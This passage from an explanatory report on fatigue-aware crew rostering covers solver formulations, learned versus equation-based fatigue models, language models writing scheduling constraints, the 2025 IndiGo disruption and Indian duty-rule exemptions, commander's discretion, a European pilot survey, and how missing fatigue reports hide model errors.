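Suppose a = hours awake − 16, for up to 24 hours awake, so L = −16 and U = 8. After 18 hours awake, a is 2. Setting z to 0 would force h to 0, which violates h ≥ 2, so the solver must set z to 1, which makes h exactly 2. After 10 hours, a is −6, so z must be 0 and h is 0. If the network predicts KSS = 4 + 0.5 × h, a KSS limit of 7 allows at most 22 hours awake.

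A planner needs this conversion only when the solver itself chooses the inputs, not when the software scores complete work sequences before the final choice.

Neither kind of model is reliable far from its training data. A tree gives a 16-hour shift the same score as a 12-hour one if no shift in the data was longer than 12 hours, while a network extends its last straight line. Designers can require each new schedule x to be a weighted average of schedules x_i that people have worked:

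x = Σ λ_i x_i, with Σ λ_i = 1 and every λ_i ≥ 0

This constraint is linear, so a solver can enforce it. But if the records contain only 5 a.m. and 10 p.m. starts, it allows their average, a 1.30 p.m. start that nobody has worked. And the more inputs describe a schedule, the more often the constraint excludes a reasonable new one because it falls outside the averages. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* cites an argument that learning in high dimensions always amounts to extrapolation.

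A solver can also enforce a performance curve that has not been measured in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) divides decisions between a person and an AI system, using a curve in which the person's performance improves during a warm-up and then declines with workload. The experiment used simulated people who follow this curve, so it shows that an optimizer can use a time-on-task effect, which the three-process model lacks, but not that real workers follow the curve.

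### When a language model writes the constraints

In the SCHEDBench tests, language models wrote schedules directly. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 84.0% of 470 problems when given a plain description, but for only 61.5% when Sharma and Sharma varied the order, theme and wording without changing the problem.

The alternative is to have the language model formulate the problem for a solver. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared both approaches on 300 job-shop and project-scheduling problems. An independent program checked every schedule.

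| Model | Valid when it wrote the schedule | Valid when it wrote solver code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% | 12.0% |

Ten of the 13 models did better with a solver, and three did worse. The small Qwen model reached 55.3% when it wrote in a scheduling language with seven commands and a fixed program translated its output for the solver. Using this language gives the model fewer ways to make a mistake, but it can still omit a constraint. Newer models would probably fail less often.

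A solver can report that a plan is optimal even when the model it solved leaves something out. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote reached an "optimal" result 478 times, and 36 of those results were wrong. Constraint errors made up 42.7% of the errors that *OR-License* (2026) recorded for the newer Claude Opus 5. Asking the same agent to check its work is of limited help, because its checks can share its misreading of the task (*VERAS*, 2026). Adding a separate verification agent and task-specific checks raised the pass rate on one benchmark from 35.5% to 43.0%.

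Ordinary wording can also turn a hard limit into a soft one. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) used a language model to separate requirements from preferences in a formal grammar before a fixed program wrote the solver code. The method found the correct optimum in 88.5% of 355 problems with soft constraints, compared with 84.8% for the best alternative. Many of the problems signalled priority through words such as "must" and "should". A safety manual's rule that crews "should" have 10 hours of rest could easily reach the solver as a preference.

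Planners can avoid most of this risk by having a person write and test the fatigue limits and hours rules once, as fixed code that the language model can't edit. The language model then handles what changes from week to week, such as staffing needs and requests for days off. A separate program, written from the regulation rather than from the language model's output, checks the finished roster.

### What a learned model gains and loses

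The best argument for a learned model is that the average hides dangerous differences between people. A single limit on the average score either fails to protect people like the most vulnerable crew members in the simulated space mission or needlessly restricts the resilient ones. Learned models can also include workload if a company has the data.

The argument for hand-built equations is that their predictions stay sensible on schedules nobody has tried. With a fixed body clock and no sleep inertia, the three-process equations never predict that an extra hour of sleep before a shift will make someone more tired. A random forest fitted to a few dozen people might predict this because of one unusual volunteer, and an optimizer would exploit the error by shortening rests. Developers can train some models so that predicted fatigue never rises with more sleep, and a planning system should use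 only learned limits that have this property.

Approval rules also favour fixed equations. Under the US passenger-rail rule, each release of a model needs approval, and a model that adjusts itself after every test is arguably a new version each time. A supplier might seek approval for the updating method, with limits on how much a parameter can change. But few companies have enough accident records for the Federal Railroad Administration's test, and fewer have wearable data to go with them.

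These considerations suggest keeping the hand-built score and the hours rules as the hard constraints, and using a learned model only to tighten them or to flag a duty for a person to review. The company would then lose some of the savings expected from personal limits, because resilient workers couldn't take on more than the common limit allows.

### Monitoring workers and setting personal limits

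A personal model needs personal data, much of it collected outside working hours, such as an under-mattress sensor's record of when someone is in bed. A reaction-time profile may point to a sleep disorder, and continuous cameras can raise privacy concerns, as Bosch and colleagues note. Some designs keep the raw data away from the employer. *The CAPSARII Approach to Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors* (2026), from a European military project, proposes training a shared model without pooling everyone's data. The planner could receive only a pass or fail for each duty, although repeated failures would still reveal that a worker tires easily.

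Using the data for discipline would also make it less accurate. A worker who loses overtime after a bad score has a reason to drink coffee before the test, and one who wants fewer night shifts can press the button slowly. Workers can also satisfy a device without being alert. Bosch and colleagues cite research on vigilance pedals in train cabs, which drivers learned to operate automatically while their awareness declined. Companies should therefore separate fatigue data from performance reviews and protect the pay of anyone the software removes from a duty.

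Whether one worker's limit may differ from a colleague's depends on the country and on whether the limit is stricter or looser. Legal limits on hours apply to everyone, so a company can set a stricter limit for one person but can't let a resilient worker exceed the legal one. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and some fatigue tests may count as medical examinations. In the European Union, data protection law gives health data extra protection. The EU's AI Act treats systems that allocate work according to personal traits as high-risk, but its ban on reading workers' emotions does not cover detecting fatigue.

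Discrimination law may also require the company to justify personal limits that give older workers or people with a sleep disorder fewer night shifts, and so less night pay. A stricter limit would be easier to defend if it rested on job-related evidence and didn't reduce pay.

With a looser limit, an optimizer that knows who copes best with lost sleep will give those people most of the night shifts, because that is the easiest way to meet the limit. Some of them will only have looked resilient because of a few lucky test results. Those who really are resilient would still take on more of the long-term harm of night work, which a score for the next shift doesn't measure. An equal cap on everyone's nights would prevent this.

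## Running the limit in service: disruptions, exemptions and fatigue reports

A roster can pass every limit when the planner publishes it and break one a week later because of fog, a failed engine or a sick pilot. Sometimes no legal roster exists to begin with. In the control-room example, the night worker's second shift peaked at a KSS of 7.02, and the company had nobody else to call. A company in that position can cancel the work, relax the limit, or let a person override the software.

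### When no plan meets every limit

A solver that has only hard constraints reports that the problem has no solution and stops, which is no help to a dispatcher at 5 p.m. A programmer can get a usable answer by letting the solver cancel work at a price:

minimize Σ c_j x_j + Σ k_i u_i

so that, for every flight i, u_i + Σ x_j = 1 over the candidates that contain flight i.

The variable u_i is 1 if the airline cancels flight i, and k_i is the cost of cancelling it. The solver can now always find a plan, since it could cancel every flight, and no crew in the plan exceeds a fatigue limit. If the fatigue limit were soft instead, the solver would assign a crew over the limit whenever the penalty was less than the cost of cancelling.

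Cancelling work removes the risk only where the work can stop. A ward full of patients needs a nurse at 4 a.m. even if no legal roster exists. Minimum staffing is also a safety limit, so a hospital has to decide which beds it would close and when it would use a very tired nurse rather than leave a shift uncovered.

Dispatchers and their managers are badly placed to decide when to relax a limit because they are held responsible for cancellations. A safety manager outside the operations department could be responsible for the company's fatigue threshold and rank in advance which work to drop first. Only the regulator should relax a legal limit. US passenger railroads, similarly, must submit schedules to their regulator if the schedules fail the fatigue threshold but the railroad considers them operationally necessary.

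Decisions about relaxing fatigue limits are better made early. On the day of a disruption, everyone can see the stranded passengers, while the added risk from one tired crew is tiny, so each relaxation looks reasonable by itself. Deciding early also costs less, because an airline that runs next season's timetable through its optimizer under new rules learns how many flights it can't staff (the sum of the u_i) before it has sold most of the tickets.

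### India's new rules and the IndiGo disruption

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter duty and rest rules for pilots in early 2025 and introduced them in two stages. According to Civilsdaily, an exam-preparation site, weekly rest rose from 36 to 48 hours on July 1. On November 1, the regulator lengthened the period defined as night and capped night landings at two. Software can check these rules exactly from the timetable, so errors in a fatigue model did not cause the trouble that followed.

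IndiGo, India's largest airline, could not staff its timetable under the new rules. From December 3 to 5, 2025, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). IndiGo operated nearly 2,300 flights a day, so the cancellations amounted to more than a third of its flights over the three days.

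A four-member committee set up by the regulator put "over-optimisation of operations" first among the causes. It found that managers had focused on getting the most out of crews and aircraft. According to Deccan Herald, the committee said rosters "were designed to maximise duty periods", with minimal recovery margins. The airline was also short of pilots. Free Press Journal reports that IndiGo had 5,463 pilots in March 2025 and about 5,085 by December, a 7% fall while the rules were increasing the number it needed. IndiGo also underestimated the crew buffer it required by nearly 15%.

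There is less evidence about software. India TV (2026) lists inadequate support from the network-planning and flight-scheduling technology among the findings, and NDTV includes "weak software systems" among the primary causes, but News On AIR's summary of the causes does not mention software. The reports give numbers for the staffing finding and describe specific rostering practices, but their descriptions of the software finding are too general to show whether a program failed or worked as managers had set it up to.

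The causes also made each other worse. An optimizer that minimizes cost will use up any spare crew time that no constraint protects, so a company that wants a reserve has to add it as a constraint. Flapone's *DGCA Exemption for IndiGo on 'Pilot Rest Periods' Ends Today* reports that by the time the exemption ended, IndiGo had raised its crew buffer to 3% and had seven sets of crew per aircraft, up from fewer than six in December.

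The regulator responded to the disruption by relaxing the night rules for IndiGo's Airbus A320 pilots. The table compares that exemption with the rule and with the later relaxations Sam describes in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*.

| | Night runs from | Landings allowed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from November 2025 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 2 |
| IndiGo's exemption, to February 10, 2026 | Midnight to 5 a.m. | Up to 6 |
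| Relaxation, now running to March 31, 2027 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Up to 3 in certain periods, with conditions such as rest of twice the duty length |

The exemption helped get passengers moving, and the regulator monitored IndiGo's flights while it lasted. News On AIR's *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (2026) reports that the exemption ended on schedule. The regulator noted that other airlines had managed the change, yet the exemption gave the loosest limit to the airline that had prepared worst. This gives airlines less reason to hire if they expect similar relief.

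The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.5 million), cautioned the chief executive and relieved the head of the operations control centre of operational duties. The Siasat Daily's *2025 IndiGo crisis* reports that one part of the fine was for inadequate buffers in roster planning. The regulator also demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees tied to reforms, according to The Wire. Most of the fine was a charge of 3 million rupees for each day of non-compliance up to February 10, the day the exemption ended. That daily charge works out to about 1,300 rupees ($14) per flight, which is a very low penalty for a soft limit.

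IndiGo said it had been reviewing the resilience of its internal processes since the disruption. In commitments that the Competition Commission of India published for comment, it offered to set up a permanent crisis group and make planned network changes during large disruptions, which would allow some of these decisions to be made before the day of operation.

### Temporary relaxations that continued

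In March 2026, the regulator also let Air India fly longer routes with two pilots because Iranian and Iraqi airspace was closed, as Rediff's *Gulf War Fallout* (2026) reports. According to Lokmat Times, the regulator raised the flight-time limit by 1 hour 30 minutes to 11 hours 30 minutes, and the duty limit by 1 hour 45 minutes to 11 hours 45 minutes, until April 30. It also waived a 30-minute buffer that planners had to leave in rosters, which reduced the protection against exceeding the longer limits on routes that were already running long.

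In September 2026, after a pilot's death, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the regulator to enforce the duty rules in full and withdraw the exemptions. The New Indian Express' *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours* (2026) quotes the federation's complaint that temporary exemptions "have become prolonged operational practices". The federation counted at least six pilots who had died on duty or during work-related activities since November 2023, but said that no official investigation had established a link with fatigue. It also asked for a fatigue risk management programme, including sleep scientists, confidential reporting and fatigue modelling, because it did not think duty limits were enough.

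Airlines say they need more time. According to Sam, they estimate that the revised rules could require about 25% more pilots, at a time of high fuel prices and longer routes. IndiGo's managing director wants the rules reviewed and says they reduce cockpit productivity and raise costs, Free Press Journal reports in *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*.

In mid-October, the regulator said it would not ease the rules from March 2027 (Hindustan Times, *No easing of pilot duty rules from March*, 2026). It then extended the existing relaxations, which had been due to end on October 31, to March 31, 2027. This was the third extension, and it added five months of looser limits. On October 21, the pilots' federation had written to the aviation minister to ask for staffing data from each airline and a written safety assessment before any extension (Free Press Journal, *Pilots'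 Body Opposes DGCA Flight Duty Norms Extension Till March*). That request is reasonable, because the 25% figure comes from the companies that would have to pay for the pilots.

### The captain's right to extend a duty

European rules give captains some flexibility on the day, called commander's discretion. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.205 Flight duty period (FDP)*, the British version of the rule, a captain can extend a duty by up to two hours, or three if the flight carries extra pilots. The cause must be unforeseen and arise at or after the crew's reporting time. EASA's *Commander's discretion ORO.FTL.205(f)* (2018) gives bad weather, equipment faults and air traffic delays as examples, and tells airlines to leave enough margin in their schedules that captains don't routinely need to extend duties.

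The captain must first ask every crew member how alert they are. If the circumstances could cause severe fatigue, the captain must shorten the duty or lengthen the rest instead. The captain reports each extension to the airline, and if the extension exceeds one hour, the airline must send the regulator a copy of the report within 28 days. The airline may not punish anyone for the decision. In the United States, the FAA's *§ 117.19 Flight duty period extensions* lets the captain and the airline agree before take-off to add up to two hours, and the airline must report the extension within 10 days.

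The captain's two-hour extension can add less than two hours to the planned duty. A crew that starts in the morning and makes two flights has a basic limit of 13 hours, which the airline can plan to extend to 14. If a diversion adds a third flight, the basic limit drops to 12 hours 30 minutes. The captain's extension applies to that figure, so the crew can work for up to 14 hours 30 minutes, only half an hour more than planned. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, uses a similar example and stresses that EASA has not declared two extra hours safe.

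A fatigue model may not help the captain decide whether to extend a duty. Suppose a pilot gets up at 7 a.m., doesn't nap, and reports at 5 p.m. for two flights. The basic limit ends the duty at 4 a.m., and the extension could take it to 6 a.m. The refitted three-process equations give a peak KSS of about 7.5 either way, because the body clock is at its lowest shortly before 5 a.m. and the model doesn't include time on task. But with the extension, the pilot would spend four and a half hours above 7 instead of two and a half. Software that limits only the highest score would not count those extra two hours.

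### The 2026 European pilot survey

The European Cockpit Association commissioned the consultancy Baines Simmons to analyse an online survey of pilots in 32 countries. The survey ran from August 4 to September 7, 2026, and EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) gives results from 7,198 responses.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Usually fly without reporting when fatigue makes them unfit | 24.2% |
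| Usually report themselves unfit because of fatigue | 37.2% |
| Usually report sick | 16.8% |
| Flew while too fatigued to work, past three months | 52% |
| At least slightly concerned about consequences of refusing an extension | 69.1% |
| Trust their airline's fatigue reporting system | 11.9% |

The poll was voluntary, so tired or angry pilots were probably more likely to answer. The association that commissioned it is also campaigning for stronger reporting protections. These figures are therefore not rates for all European pilots. TravelDailyNews reports that an earlier survey by the same consultancy found almost the same level of trust, 12%, so the result is unlikely to be chance, but the same kind of pilot may have answered both times.

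Some of the coverage overstated the survey's findings. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that 76.8% of surveyed pilots had at least one microsleep in the cockpit in four weeks. According to EconoTimes, that figure also counts head nodding and difficulty staying alert, so it does not show how many pilots fell asleep.

Walsh also reports that 38.3% of respondents had used commander's discretion in the previous four weeks, and 15.2% had used it at least twice. That is at least 0.53 uses per respondent, or at least one duty in 28 if a pilot works about 15 duties in four weeks. This seems frequent for a measure that EASA calls exceptional, although the survey covered the busiest part of the year.

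Pilots' fear of refusing an extension matters most for a hard limit. If a captain expects trouble for refusing, the limit is in practice two hours longer than the one the planner entered. Franklin (2026), in *Watch for Fatigue*, an article on EASA's website, warns that managers can pressure captains without formally punishing them, for example by questioning them more closely when they decline an extension.

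### How missing reports hide the model's errors

Companies use fatigue reports to check whether their model misses tired people, as the test of Insights at a US airline did. Suppose fatigue makes 100 pilots unfit in a month, and the model had flagged 40 of their duties and passed the other 60. The share of misses the company measures depends on which of those pilots file reports.

| | On flagged duties | On passed duties | Share the model appears to miss |
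|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit pilots | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Reports, if half report in both groups | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Reports, if 60% report on flagged duties and 20% on passed ones | 24 | 12 | 33% |

If reports go missing at random, the company undercounts the misses but still gets the right error rate. The last row is worse because the model appears to catch two thirds of the unfit pilots when it catches only 40%. A manager who sees only 12 misses might loosen the limit. This pattern of missing reports is plausible, since a pilot may find it harder to complain about a duty that the company's software has approved.

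Fatigue reports also miss pilots who call in sick because of fatigue, since their absences are recorded separately. A model trained on these reports would have all the same gaps. It could mistake the bases where pilots trust their managers, and so report more fatigue, for the most tiring places to work.

A fall in fatigue reports is not evidence that a roster has improved, because people who see no result from reporting have little reason to continue. In the earlier Baines Simmons survey, only 10.8% of pilots said that fatigue reports had led their airline to make operational changes.

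### A routine for keeping the limit honest

The company should log every override, including extensions too short to be reported to the regulator and extensions that captains refused. Each entry should record the limit, the score before and after, the reason, the person who decided, and the alternative they rejected. If an override changes a limit for more than one duty, the software should restore the old value on a set end date. The Indian extensions show that an end date alone is not enough, so someone must also check well beforehand whether there will be enough staff.

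The log is most useful for finding patterns. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FTL.205(f) Flight Duty Period (FDP)* calls for airlines to regularly review the pairings on which captains used discretion. If captains extend 5% of duties overall, a pairing flown 20 times should have about one extension, and would have four or more by chance only 1.6% of the time. In a network of 500 such pairings, about eight would have four or more extensions by chance, so a high count is a reason to look at the schedule before blaming anyone.

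The next check is to score the schedule people worked as well as the published one. Duties that passed as planned but failed as worked show where the timetable relies on everything going right. If an evening pairing regularly finishes 40 minutes late, the planner should enter the usual finishing time and use the optimizer to check whether the pairing is still legal.

To count false negatives, the company has to ask crews whose duties the model passed, rather than wait for them to report fatigue. It could pick 300 passed duties at random and have the crews rate their sleepiness near the end, sending their answers to someone outside their management. If 30 of the 300 duties get a KSS of 7 or higher, the true rate among passed duties is probably between 7% and 14%. The company also needs to follow up with crews who don't answer, since they may be the most tired or the least trusting.

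Any new software release, solver setting or type of schedule needs another test. Before a release goes live, the planner can score several hundred past rosters with the old and new versions and examine every roster that changes from fail to pass. A first night-freight route or a new base also needs measurements from its own crews. After a change to the optimizer, the company should repeat the trial on 24 randomly chosen rosters.
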